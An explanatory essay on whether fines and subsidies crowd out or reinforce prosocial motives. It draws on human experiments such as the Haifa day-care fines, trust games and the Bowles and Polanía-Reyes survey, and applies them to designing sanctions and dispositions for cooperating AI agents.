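# Do penalties reinforce or displace prosocial dispositions? Incentives and social preferences in remedies for AI agents

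## Incentives, social preferences and the choice of remedy for AI agents

An incentive, such as a fine, a subsidy or a bonus, changes the costs or benefits of an act. Social preferences are motives, such as altruism, reciprocity and commitment to a norm, that lead people to help others more than they would if they only wanted the largest payoff for themselves. Both can get people to contribute to a shared good, and for most of the history of economics theorists assumed that neither affected the other. Experiments with people have since shown that this is often false. A fine can weaken the motive that made people behave well before they were fined, and sometimes it strengthens that motive. The question of how the two interact now also arises for AI agents, which are programs, mostly built on large language models, that negotiate, buy, write code and use shared resources for a person or firm.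 Designers can penalize these agents, build them to give weight to other people's interests, or do both. It is not settled whether doing both achieves as much as the two effects added together.

### Loyal agents and bad collective results

An agent's principal is the person or firm it works for, and a loyal agent faithfully pursues its principal's goals. Most principals want loyalty, but it can lead to bad outcomes when many agents draw on the same resource. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of an online service that limits how much traffic it will accept and is used by many AI assistants, each working for a different user. An assistant can call the service as often as its user could wish, or it can hold back. If too many call heavily, the service slows down for everybody, even though nothing has malfunctioned.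 The assistants do not know one another, have no channel for agreeing on a norm, and act too fast for their users to approve each call. A cruder version of this has already happened when companies' crawlers, competing to download training data, knocked some small code-hosting websites offline.

Economists study this kind of problem with the public goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money but the group gains when everyone pays into a common pool. In Fehr and Gächter's (1999) *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, players in groups of four each received 20 tokens, which they could keep or contribute to a project. Every contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including the contributor. Contributing a token therefore left the player 0.6 tokens worse off but returned 1.6 tokens to the group in total.

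| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 80 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Four | 32 | – | 128 |

If all four players keep their tokens, each ends up with 20. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. But a lone free rider in a group of contributors keeps 20 and collects 24 from the project, for a total of 44. Whatever the other three do, a player who cares only about tokens does best to contribute nothing, and four such players end up with 20 each. Real players also drift toward contributing nothing. In Fehr and Gächter's sessions without a punishment option, 53 to 75 percent of players contributed nothing in the tenth and last round, and the others contributed little.

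The gap between 44 and 24 matters for AI agents because users can copy the strategies that earn more. Willis and colleagues had three language models write strategies for this game and two similar ones, under instructions to favour either the group or the player itself. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy higher-earning peers. In the larger groups, the selfish strategies took over and total earnings fell to a low level. Imitation can have this effect even if no agent is badly made. The simulation used fixed strategies and no communication, and Willis and colleagues present the result as the direction in which imitation pushes a population, without claiming how quickly a real one would get there.

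### Two kinds of remedy

One response is to change the game through an institutional remedy, which consists of rules, a way to monitor compliance, and sanctions. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule or norm, such as a fine, lost access, a reputational mark or plain disapproval. A fine is therefore both a sanction and an incentive, while a subsidy is only an incentive. In the game above, a fine of more than 0.6 tokens for each token kept would make contributing the better choice even for a wholly selfish player. At 0.65 per token, the lone free rider pays 13 and falls from 44 to 31, which is less than the 32 it would earn by contributing. Players can also enforce contributions themselves. When Fehr and Gächter let people pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of what players had, depending on the treatment.

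In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Emanuel Tewolde argues that platforms where AI agents from different companies meet should make cooperation serve each agent's own interests. Platform operators have little control over the agents' objectives, and they cannot assume that every agent has received the same moral instruction or that such instruction would survive strong pressure to earn more. His team had six language models play one another in a set of social dilemmas, scoring the results so that 0 meant everyone chose the selfish action and 1 meant full cooperation. The average score was 0.072 with no mechanism in place. Letting players sign contracts that moved payoffs between them according to how they acted raised it to 0.801, without requiring any player to value another's welfare. When the researchers let the better-earning models spread through the population, the score rose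 to 0.999 with contracts and fell to 0.021 without any mechanism.

The alternative is a dispositional remedy, which changes the players by giving the agent a prosocial disposition: a stable tendency to give weight to others' interests, or to norms, even when this somewhat hinders its own task. This definition does not assume that the agent feels anything. Each token contributed in the game costs the giver 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total. A player who values another player's token at more than half of one of their own will therefore contribute without a fine.

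Dispositions still matter even though contracts can reach 0.999, because those contracts covered simple games in which everyone could see what everyone did. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) describe two firms whose agents build software together. A contract can stop either agent from abandoning the work, but it cannot secure real effort if nobody can verify it, so self-interested agents do only the minimum the contract enforces. The paper includes a proof that some loss of this kind remains under any rule when the rule cannot distinguish situations that call for different actions and the agents care only about their own payoffs. Agents that give enough weight to others' welfare can close the gap. Huang and colleagues concede that the proof fails where a contract can cover everything, or where unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. They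 regard such cases as unrealistic, which seems fair for open-ended work but less obviously fair for something like a traffic limit.

The dispositional remedy also has a weakness. In the table, three contributors facing one free rider get 24 each, while the free rider gets 44. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can bring down a cooperative group.

So each remedy is weak roughly where the other is strong, and the natural advice is to use both. That advice usually assumes that the incentive and the motive affect behaviour independently, so that their effects add. Economists call this assumption separability. In the game, if a player values other people's tokens at a quarter of their own, that concern offsets 0.3 of the 0.6 that each contributed token costs, and a fine of slightly more than 0.3 covers the rest. A designer could measure the disposition first and then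 set the fine to fill the gap, but this works only if the player still values others' tokens at a quarter of their own once the fine is in force.

Sometimes an incentive changes the motive. Suppose a fine of 0.35 per token leads the player to see the matter as a transaction, and the weight on others' tokens drops from a quarter to a tenth. The fine supplies 0.35 and the remaining concern supplies 0.12, which together are too little to make the player contribute. This is crowding out, in which the incentive weakens social preferences and its total effect is therefore smaller than its direct effect on costs and benefits. Incentive and motive are then substitutes, because the more there is of one, the less the other adds. If a fine of only 0.1 destroyed the player's concern altogether, it would replace a push of 0.3 with a push of 0.1 and leave the player further from contributing than before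 the fine, which economists call strong crowding out.

A fine can also strengthen the player's concern for others. If the fine and the social motive were separable, a fine of 0.2 would not be enough, since adding it to the social motive of 0.3 gives only 0.5. But if the fine persuades the player that the group takes the norm seriously, and the weight on others rises to 0.4, the social motive rises to 0.48. The total is then 0.68, and the player contributes. This is called crowding in, and here incentive and motive are complements.

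Proposals for governing AI agents seldom discuss the possibility that a sanction changes an agent's prosocial disposition. *Institutional AI* (2026), which sets out a framework of runtime rules for groups of agents, calls for sanctions that change an agent's payoff calculations while remaining "agnostic to model internals". This is a sensible aim, since a regulator or platform often cannot see inside a model. But a designer can safely ignore the internals only if the sanction leaves them unchanged or is large enough to produce the desired behaviour on its own. Huang and colleagues use the words "substitutes" and "complements" to compare how much welfare each remedy adds. A good contract leaves little for prosocial agents to improve when it covers everything, and a great deal when it does not. They do not test whether a contract changes the agents' disposition.

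### From paid blood to the 2012 survey

John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that political economy treats man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth", a simplification that worked well for questions about prices and trade. The best-known challenge to it came from outside economics. In 1971 Richard Titmuss, professor of social administration at the London School of Economics, published *The Gift Relationship*, which compared how Britain and the United States collected blood. British donors were unpaid, while American hospitals relied partly on paid donors. *Blood, Politics, and Social Science* recounts that the book followed long and eventful dealings with the Institute of Economic Affairs, a think tank that wanted to extend pricing to social services. In the summary published in The Public Interest, Titmuss argued that the American system wasted more blood, often ran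 short of it, and was more likely to give patients hepatitis. AcaWiki's summary of *The gift relationship* also records his bolder claim that paying for blood reduces its supply as well as its quality.

Resistance to that last claim was understandable. Payment gives donors an extra option and takes none away, so people who liked giving blood for free could apparently go on doing so while others gave for the money. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, two of the most prominent economists of the time, replied to the book. Dissent's *The Blood Debate and Altruism* reports that both men praised the exposé and were cooler about other parts. Solow, in *Blood and Thunder*, thought the comparison of the two countries was probably "a devastating and unanswerable indictment" of the American system. Arrow complained that Titmuss offered no theory of why buying blood should lead to more waste. Bowles and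 Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, judged that there had been strong reasons for doubt in 1971, since there was little hard evidence that social preferences had much influence on behaviour and even less that incentives undermined them.

In the early 1970s the psychologist Edward Deci had students work on a puzzle, paid half of them a dollar for each one they solved, and later watched what they did in unpaid free time. Those who had been paid played with the puzzle less. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey brought this work into economics and in 1997 named the effect "crowding out". His motivation crowding theory holds that payment makes an act more attractive, as in ordinary economics, but may also weaken the motive a person already had. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. Reviews that pooled the psychological experiments reached conflicting conclusions,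 and studies of blood donors, the case Titmuss wrote about, have produced mixed results.

By 2012, there was enough laboratory work for Bowles and Polanía-Reyes to ask directly whether incentives and social preferences are substitutes or complements. They open with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the White House in the early 1950s. When Friday meetings ran late, as they often did, the chairman would propose continuing on Saturday, and nobody objected. After the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, Saturday meetings virtually disappeared. The story is weak evidence that pay displaced the staff's willingness to work, since the cost of overtime may have discouraged the chairman as much as the pay discouraged the staff.

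The evidence in the survey itself is stronger. It covers fifty economic experiments, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries, in games where one person's choice affects what others earn. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes could not observe participants' motives, so they estimated how far an incentive would have moved people if it affected only costs and benefits, compared that with how far it did move them, and attributed the difference to a change in social preferences. They found departures from separability in every type of game they examined. Crowding out was more common, but 31 percent of the studies showed crowding in. An earlier field study had also pointed to crowding out. When day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late.

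Those percentages are weak evidence of how often crowding happens outside the laboratory. Economists run such games because they give players room to be generous, so there is generosity for an incentive to damage. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that one can learn little from the results about shopping or cleaning hotel rooms. They are also cautious about why the effects occur, because few of the experiments were designed to separate one cause from another. The survey does establish that, with people, one cannot assume that the effects of incentives and social preferences simply add up. Their sum may overstate or understate the combined effect, depending on the incentive and who imposes it.

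A penalty may not make an AI agent worse off, a difficulty that did not arise with Titmuss's donors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that an agent working for an organization faces no real consequences for breaking that organization's standards. A sanction on an agent might be a deduction during training, a warning in its instructions or the loss of a tool, and any of these might change its disposition or leave it untouched. A platform that intends to rely on both remedies therefore needs to know when a sanction would reinforce the prosocial disposition an agent's developers gave it, and when it would displace that disposition.

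## Separability: when incentives and social preferences simply add up

Testing whether incentives and motives add up requires predicting how people would behave if they did. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes derive their prediction from a model that follows earlier work by Bowles and Sung-Ha Hwang. The model covers state-dependent preferences, which are motives whose strength depends on the situation, so any effect an incentive has on a motive ends when the incentive is removed. They use a separate model for motives that people learn under an incentive and keep afterwards.

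### The terms of the model

Each member of a group chooses how much to contribute to a shared project. Call that amount a, and call the whole group's contributions A. Every unit in the project is worth φ to each member, including the one who contributed it. Contributing a units costs g(a), and each further unit costs more than the one before. A planner, who might be a government or a platform, may pay a subsidy s on each unit. Finally, the member has social preferences, which make each unit contributed worth an extra v to them. Their overall payoff, or utility, is

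u = φA − g(a) + a(s + v)

Everything here is material except v, which stands for any other motive for contributing, such as pleasure in other people's gains, satisfaction in keeping to a norm, or the wish to be a certain kind of person. The model does not distinguish among these.

Under separability v would be a fixed number. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes let it depend on the subsidy:

v = λ0(1 + λc + sλm), where λc counts only if s is positive

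The baseline λ0 is the strength of the motive when there is no incentive. The categorical effect, λc, is the proportion by which the motive changes as soon as any incentive is present. The marginal effect, λm, is the proportion by which it changes with each unit of the incentive. If λc is −0.3, the presence of a subsidy removes 30 percent of the motive. If λm is −0.01, each unit of subsidy removes another 1 percent of the baseline. Either effect can also be positive, in which case it strengthens the motive.

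A person who wants the highest utility keeps contributing until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. One more unit brings in φ from the project, s from the planner and v from the person's own values, so the best response satisfies

g′(a) = φ + s + λ0(1 + λc + sλm)

where g′(a) is the cost of the next unit. The right-hand side is the total push to contribute. If the cost is a²/2, then g′(a) is simply a, and the contribution equals the push. This choice keeps the arithmetic easy, and it matters later that it is a choice.

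The same equation applies to fines. If the planner charges f for each unit by which someone falls short of a required amount, each unit they contribute saves them f, so f replaces s. People may still react differently to being fined than to being paid, so λc and λm could differ between fines and payments.

Separability holds when λc and λm are both zero, so that the push is φ + s + λ0. It also holds for anyone whose λ0 is zero, since an incentive cannot weaken a motive that person does not have.

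### A subsidy that lowers contributions

Suppose φ = 10, λ0 = 20, λc = −0.3 and λm = −0.01. With no subsidy, the person contributes 30 units, 10 out of self-interest and 20 out of social preferences. If the planner offers a subsidy of 2, it adds 2 units directly, but its presence reduces the contribution from social preferences by 30 percent, or 6 units, and its size reduces it by another 0.4. The total contribution falls to 25.6 units, whereas under separability it would have risen to 32.

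| Subsidy per unit | Selfish member (λ0 = 0) | Prosocial member, separable | Prosocial member, with crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 12 | 32 | 25.6 |
| 7.5 | 17.5 | 37.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 32 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 40 |

The last column shows both kinds of crowding out. Categorical crowding out is the sudden drop of 6 in the contribution when a subsidy is first introduced. Marginal crowding out is the weaker effect of each extra unit of subsidy after that, which raises the contribution by 0.8 units instead of the full unit it would under separability. Until the subsidy reaches 7.5, people contribute less than they did with no subsidy, which is called strong crowding out.

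Strong crowding out can also arise from the marginal effect alone. If λ0λm is below −1, each extra unit of subsidy destroys more motive than it supplies. With λm at −0.01, this would require a baseline λ0 above 100, compared with 20 in the example. A planner can overcome a categorical drop with a larger subsidy, but can only remedy a marginal effect this steep by removing the subsidy.

These straight-line formulas cannot hold for every size of incentive. In the example, the motive reaches zero at a subsidy of 70, and beyond that it would turn into a distaste for contributing. The model is best read as an approximation over the range of incentives that people have tried.

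If λc were +0.3 and λm were zero, the subsidy of 2 would raise the contribution to 38, six units more than separability predicts. This is categorical crowding in, which the economist Juan Camilo Cárdenas found among Colombian villagers who faced a small fine.

The selfish member in the table has no prosocial motive for the subsidy to displace, so the subsidy of 2 raises their contribution from 10 to 12, as standard economics predicts. The same subsidy lowers the prosocial member's contribution. In a mixed group, total contributions therefore rise only if there are more than 2.2 selfish members for every prosocial member. A planner who first tested the subsidy on selfish people would conclude that it worked.

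The damage also grows with the strength of the motive. It takes a subsidy of 3.3 to bring a person with a baseline of 10 back to where they started, 7.5 for a baseline of 20, and 20 for a baseline of 40. There is some evidence for this pattern in people. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite three experiments that measured participants' social preferences separately and found more crowding out among those with stronger preferences. In one, Bohnet and Baytelman had 353 senior executives play a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to send back. When the sender could punish a low return, the executives who had been more generous in a separate game returned less.

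In a 2009 version of their paper, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes gave a test for whether an incentive and a motive are substitutes or complements. It compares the effect of changing both together with the sum of the effects of changing each alone. In this example, a selfish member with no subsidy contributes 10. The subsidy of 2 alone adds 2 units, and a baseline of 20 alone adds 20. Together they add only 15.6, less than the sum of 22, so they are substitutes. In the crowding-in example they add 28 together, so they are complements.

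The subsidy also weakens the effect of the baseline motive. Each unit of that motive adds one unit to the contribution without a subsidy, 0.68 under a subsidy of 2, and 0.6 under a subsidy of 10. So crowding out makes whatever instilled the motive less effective at raising contributions, whether that was schooling in a person or, if anything similar happens in AI agents, a developer's training.

### What to compare an incentive with

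The effect of an incentive should be judged against the response that separability predicts. In the example, a subsidy of 10 raises the contribution from 30 to 32, and an evaluator who only compared behaviour with and without the subsidy would report a modest success. Under separability the contribution would have been 40. It fell short because the subsidy also reduced people's social motive by two fifths. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe it as a common mistake to conclude from a positive effect that no crowding out occurred.

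That benchmark is harder to get than a before-and-after comparison because it requires knowing how much the incentive would have changed behaviour if people's motives had stayed the same. In the laboratory, a researcher sets the payoffs and can calculate what purely selfish players would do at each level of the incentive. Outside the laboratory, the benchmark is usually unknown, and many experiments lack the calculation too. When an incentive raises contributions in such an experiment, the result doesn't establish whether the incentive underperformed. But if a subsidy lowers the behaviour it pays for, no benchmark is needed to see that something has gone wrong, since the direct effect alone would have raised it.

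Even a clear shortfall need not mean that people came to care less about others. Very high pay can make people too agitated to perform well, and Ariely and colleagues found that high rewards lowered performance in three experiments. People with an income target may stop working once they reach it, which is one explanation for why New York taxi drivers work fewer hours on days when they earn more per hour. A tax authority that announces stiff penalties may inadvertently tell the public that cheating is common. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes set such cases aside because the incentive backfires without changing social preferences. Experimenters have to rule them out before attributing a shortfall to social preferences, since they infer those preferences from behavior that the payoffs don't explain.

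### Estimates from a team bonus

*Relative rewards within team-based compensation* (Irlenbusch and Ruchala, 2008) reports an experiment with a usable benchmark. In it, 192 German students played an adapted public goods game in teams of four, each choosing a contribution between 0 and 120. In some teams, members received only a share of what the team produced. In others, the highest contributor also won a bonus of 12 or 60, which all four members funded equally.

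Purely selfish players would have contributed 25 units without a bonus, because the payoffs made some contribution worthwhile for everyone. The students contributed 37.04. The extra 12.04 units measure their social preferences, and under separability this extra should stay the same whatever the size of the bonus.

| Bonus | Selfish players (calculated) | Separability (calculated) | Students (observed) |
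|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37.04 | 37.04 |
| 12 | 30 | 42.04 | 38.27 |
| 60 | 50 | 62.04 | 53.12 |

Compared with no bonus, the small bonus had no significant effect on contributions, and the large one raised them by 16 units. That increase was 9 units less than separability predicts, and the students who competed for the large bonus contributed barely more than selfish players would have.

To split the shortfall into its two parts, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes drew a straight line through the average contributions at the two bonus levels. Each unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31 instead of the 0.42 expected under separability, so marginal crowding out removed about a quarter of the incentive's effect. They then extended the line back to a bonus of almost nothing, where the contribution would be 34.55. That is about 2.5 units less than students gave with no bonus, or 21 percent of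 the 12.04 units that came from social preferences. This gap is the estimate of the categorical effect, the part lost to the bonus's mere presence. At the large bonus, it accounts for 2.5 of the 9 missing units, and marginal crowding out for the rest.

The 9-unit shortfall is more reliable than its split between the two crowding effects. The model estimates three unknowns, the baseline and the two crowding effects, from three averages, so it fits exactly whatever the data are. The data therefore can't show whether a straight line is the right shape. If contributions levelled off or rose faster between a bonus of 0 and a bonus of 12, the 21 percent figure would change, and it already depends on a small difference between averages.

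The bonus was also a prize for outdoing one's teammates. Irlenbusch and Ruchala suggest that the competition crowded out voluntary cooperation, and a bonus on each unit, without a contest, might have done less harm. Dutcher (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*, found that competitive incentives generally did worse than noncompetitive ones, and that a larger bonus did not raise effort enough to make up for the help that teammates stopped giving one another. But people may stop helping a rival they care about as much as ever, because helping now lowers their own chance of the prize. This direct effect of the incentive on payoffs is compatible with separability.

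### When a little money does worse than none

If incentives have a categorical effect, meaning that their mere presence lowers contributions, but contributions then rise with the size of the incentive, small incentives should do worse than none and large ones better. Uri Gneezy reported this pattern in 2003. Marginal crowding out alone cannot produce it in the linear model, because contributions would either rise or fall steadily as the incentive grew. The pattern is therefore a sign of a categorical effect, if the data are reliable.

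The best-known data of this kind come from *Effort for Payment* (Heyman and Ariely, 2004), in which 614 students rated, on a scale from 1 to 11, how likely the average student would be to help load a sofa into a van. Some read that helpers would get 50 cents, some that they would get five dollars, and some read nothing about payment. Expected help was lower for 50 cents than for no pay, and higher for five dollars than for 50 cents. When the reward was a candy bar or a box of chocolates, with no price mentioned, its size made no significant difference.

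Two further experiments measured effort. In one, 159 students spent three minutes dragging circles across a computer screen, a deliberately dull task. Students paid 10 cents did less than unpaid students. Those paid four dollars did more than the 10-cent group but about ten drags fewer than the unpaid group, though that last difference was not statistically significant. In the other, 90 students worked on number puzzles, the last of which had no solution, and Heyman and Ariely timed how long they kept trying. Students paid 50 cents gave up sooner than unpaid students. Those paid five dollars lasted longer than the 50-cent group but, again, no longer than the unpaid group. The larger payment did better than no payment only in the sofa question, which was hypothetical.

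Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated from the sofa answers that the mere presence of money reduced willingness to help by 27 percent. They could not estimate a marginal effect, because nobody knows how much five dollars would have raised a selfish student's willingness to help.

In an *Expression of Concern* about these results, the journal's editor and Ariely himself stated that problems with the reported analyses "undermine confidence in these data and the conclusions drawn from them" (Bauer and Ariely 2021). Francis (2023) tried to reconstruct the analyses from the published graphs and found sample sizes that would reproduce almost all of the test statistics, though some of the sizes were odd, with groups ranging from 36 to 136 students. He concluded that the original inferences might be valid but that verifying them fully would require the data.

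A replication is more informative than either. Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help, Yet More So for Cash*, put the sofa question to more than 3,000 people in two preregistered studies, with hypotheses and analysis plans published beforehand. In the first, each of 2,203 Americans saw only one version of the question.

| Expected help with the sofa (1 to 11) | No payment mentioned | 50 cents | Five dollars |
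|---|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one version | 6.15 | 3.63 | 7.15 |
| Each person saw every version | 5.15 | 5.35 | 7.98 |

The first row shows the pattern of a categorical drop, and the drop from no pay to 50 cents is larger than in the original. Extending a line back from the two cash figures, as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes did with the original, gives an expected rating of about 3.2 for a payment close to zero, roughly half the unpaid rating. The second row shows no such drop. Its 999 British participants rated every version, always starting with the one that mentioned no payment, and expected slightly more help for 50 cents than for nothing. Imada and colleagues suggest that the unpaid version served as a baseline that made any reward look attractive, or that participants guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly. They also found that people expected more help for a larger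 gift than for a smaller one, contrary to the original.

Which design is more realistic depends on the case. A stranger on the street gets a single offer, as in the first row. Someone who starts being paid for something they had long done for free has experienced both conditions, which is closer to the second row. Participants in both studies predicted what others would do, and such predictions can be wrong. The replication therefore supports a categorical effect of small payments in one kind of setting, but gives no reason to expect it everywhere.

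### Three things called "substitutes"

People call incentives and social preferences substitutes in three different situations, and only one of them violates separability.

In the situation described so far, the subsidy of 2 weakens the motive, reducing what the person's values contribute from 20 to 13.6. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes have this kind of weakening in mind.

An incentive can also have no effect because the motive is already strong enough. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a player who cares enough about the others contributes all 20 tokens without a fine. A fine gives the player more reason to contribute, but the player has no tokens left to give. The player's concern for others is intact, and the fine would matter again if that concern faded. Huang and colleagues' comparison of contracts with prosocial agents shows a similar limit, but there a complete contract leaves the motive little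 to add.

An experimenter can easily mistake separability for crowding out. If contributions in the worked example could not go above 30, then even under separability the subsidy of 2 would add nothing to the prosocial member's 30 units, and the two remedies together would add 20 units, although their separate effects sum to 22. A steeper cost function has a similar but milder effect. If g(a) is a³/3, the contribution is the square root of the push, so the subsidy of 2 raises a selfish member's contribution by 0.30 but a prosocial member's by only 0.18, although no motive has changed. This is why Bowles and Polanía-Reyes define crowding by the push to contribute, which equals the contribution only when costs are a²/2. A test for crowding out therefore needs participants who still have room to contribute more. That would hold for language-model agents as much as for students, since an experiment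 cannot show whether a sanction adds anything if the agents already cooperate every time.

Finally, a designer may use less of one remedy because the other is in place, even though neither weakens the other's effect. Suppose that the designer wants contributions of 32. If members are selfish, this takes a subsidy of 22. If they have a baseline of 20 and separability holds, a subsidy of 2 is enough. Because the two effects add up, the designer can measure the motive, subtract it from the target and pay for the remainder. With the crowding effects of the example, the subsidy of 2 would produce only 25.6 units, and reaching 32 would take a subsidy of 10.

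## How a penalty can weaken a prosocial motive

The categorical and marginal effects measure how much of a motive an incentive removes, but they do not explain why a fine would make someone care less about a rule they used to follow without one. A designer who wants to avoid this loss needs to know the reason. If people resent whoever imposed the fine, someone else could impose it. If they have come to see the fine as a price, changing where the money goes might help. Neither change would help much if people just dislike being controlled.

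Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe three ways an incentive can weaken a prosocial motive while the incentive is in place, which they call bad news, moral disengagement and control aversion. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole had earlier proposed another, that an incentive makes a good deed a less reliable signal about the person who does it. These explanations overlap, and many experiments fit more than one.

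### Bad news

People who face a penalty may infer that whoever set it is greedy, expects them to cheat, or knows that the task is unpleasant.

Fehr and Rockenbach tested this in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*. Students at the University of Bonn played a trust game once, in anonymous pairs. An investor and a trustee each started with 10 money units. The investor chose how much of the 10 to send the trustee and how much to ask for in return. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee then returned any amount they liked. If the investor sent 10 and the trustee returned 20, both ended with 20.

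In 45 of the pairs, the investor could also threaten a fine of 4 if the trustee returned less than the requested amount. The fine would not go to the investor, and the trustee knew whether the investor had threatened it. A selfish trustee would return nothing without the threat and at most 4 to avoid the fine, so an investor who expected selfishness had good reason to threaten it. Thirty investors made the threat and 15 chose not to.

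| Averages per pair | No fine available (24 pairs) | Investor waived the fine (15 pairs) | Investor threatened the fine (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor sent | 6.5 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Trustee returned | 7.8 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 40.6% | 47.6% | 30.3% |
| Investor ended with | 11.3 | 13.8 | 9.2 |

Investors who waived the fine earned 50 percent more than those who threatened to impose it, who on average ended up with less than the 10 units they would have kept by sending nothing. The gap arose partly because investors who waived the fine also sent more, and trustees repay generosity. But when Fehr and Rockenbach held the amounts sent and requested constant, the threat still lowered the amount returned by 4.56 units.

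The 17-percentage-point gap between the waived and the threatened fine also combines two effects. Compared with the game with no fine, the share trustees returned was about 10 points lower when the investor threatened a fine and about 7 points higher when the investor gave up the option, presumably because giving it up looked like trust. A designer who never had the option of a penalty would not get that 7-point increase.

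Fehr and Rockenbach think the fine's effect depended on how fair the investor's demand was. When the investor asked for no more than two thirds of the tripled amount, which would leave the investor earning no more than the trustee, the threat of a fine lowered the share returned from 43 to 35.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the investor asked for more, the threat lowered the share from 60.1 to 22 percent, and 46 percent of the threatened trustees returned nothing. In a second experiment, 34 of 50 new investors threatened the fine even after seeing how the earlier trustees had behaved with and without it, so ignorance does not seem to explain the threats. Apparently these investors were willing to give up earnings for the chance to punish a trustee who cheated.

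The trustees in this game knew every payoff, so they could learn only about the investor from a threat. In other settings, people can learn about the task from an incentive. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) analyzes when this should happen among people who reason well. Suppose that finishing a job is worth 6 to a worker, and that the effort costs 2 if the job is easy and 8 if it is hard. The manager knows which it is. A worker who thinks both equally likely expects a cost of 5 and does the job unpaid, for an expected gain of 1. Now suppose managers offer a bonus of 3, but only for hard jobs, because they worry that the worker has heard that the job is hard. A worker who receives the offer concludes that the job is hard and expects to gain 6 + 3 − 8 = 1, the same as without the bonus. If the bonus were 1, the worker would expect to lose 1 and would refuse a job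 that they would have done unpaid.

An incentive lowers motivation in this way only if two conditions hold. The principal must know something the worker does not, which is more likely in schools, medicine and new occupations than in standardized jobs. The principal must also be more inclined to offer the incentive when the news is bad. If managers paid bonuses mainly to people whose talent they admired, the same inference would raise motivation. In the example, the worker's estimate of the job changes but their tastes do not, so no social preference has weakened.

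*When Punishment Fails* (Houser, Xiao and colleagues, 2005) offers the strongest alternative to the bad-news reading of the trust game. The study repeated the game, but in some pairs chance decided whether the trustee faced a threat, and the trustee knew that the investor had played no part. If trustees were reacting to what a threat revealed about the investor, a random threat should have done little harm, but it did as much harm as a deliberate one. When the fine was weak compared with the amount requested, the most common response was to return nothing, whether the investor or chance had imposed the threat. Most trustees returned the requested amount when the fine was severe. Houser and colleagues conclude that a threat turns people's attention from norms to their own earnings.

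This leaves some room for the bad-news explanation, because Houser and colleagues looked almost entirely at fair requests, and Fehr and Rockenbach found their large effect with greedy ones. But the original game made it hard to separate the effect of a greedy request from that of a weak fine. The fine was always 4, so for any given transfer, a greedier request made the fine a weaker deterrent. A trustee who refuses a request for 6 saves 2 after paying the fine, while one who refuses a request for 25 saves 21. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015) found in a related game, in which one player gives another a gift and hopes for something in return, that weak punishment reduced cooperation but stronger punishment did not. They saw little evidence of spite. Their result and the results with random threats both suggest that the size of a fine matters more than resentment of the person imposing it,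 at least when that person's request is reasonable. But a weak threat should not reduce cooperation among people whose motives are intact, so something other than bad news must have displaced the trustees' motives.

### Moral disengagement

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes would look for the cause in how an incentive frames a situation. The anthropologist Alan Fiske distinguished relationships based on authority, community, equality and the market, each with its own idea of proper conduct. A fine or a payment may signal that a relationship belongs to the market, where it is acceptable to consider only one's own interests. When people stop applying their moral standards in this way, psychologists call it moral disengagement. The effect appears in its purest form when the experimenter introduces the incentive, because participants then have no reason to think badly of another player for using it.

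The usual example is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in one part of Haifa over 20 weeks in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and if parents were late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The parents' contract did not mention lateness. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of more than ten minutes. By comparison, the monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of the seventeenth week, these centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

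| Late pick-ups per centre per week (averages calculated from the figures for each centre) | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | Whole fine period (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. With about 34 children in each centre, the average there rose from roughly one late pick-up in twenty to one in nine, so most parents were punctual throughout. The other centres showed no trend.

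"A Fine Is a Price" suggests that parents at first saw the teacher who stayed late as generous and felt they should not abuse her patience. The fine then made her patience seem like a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they find convenient. Parents were probably more likely to see the fine this way because the money went to the centre's owner and looked like an addition to the monthly bill.

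The rival explanation does not depend on the parents' morals. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess whether the owner would complain, or even exclude their child, if they were late too often. When she introduced a fine of 10 shekels, they learned that lateness was a minor matter and that the fine was probably the worst she would do. Gneezy and Rustichini's small model of this, in which parents are perfectly selfish, predicts all three stages: restraint at first, more lateness under the fine, and no improvement after the fine ends.

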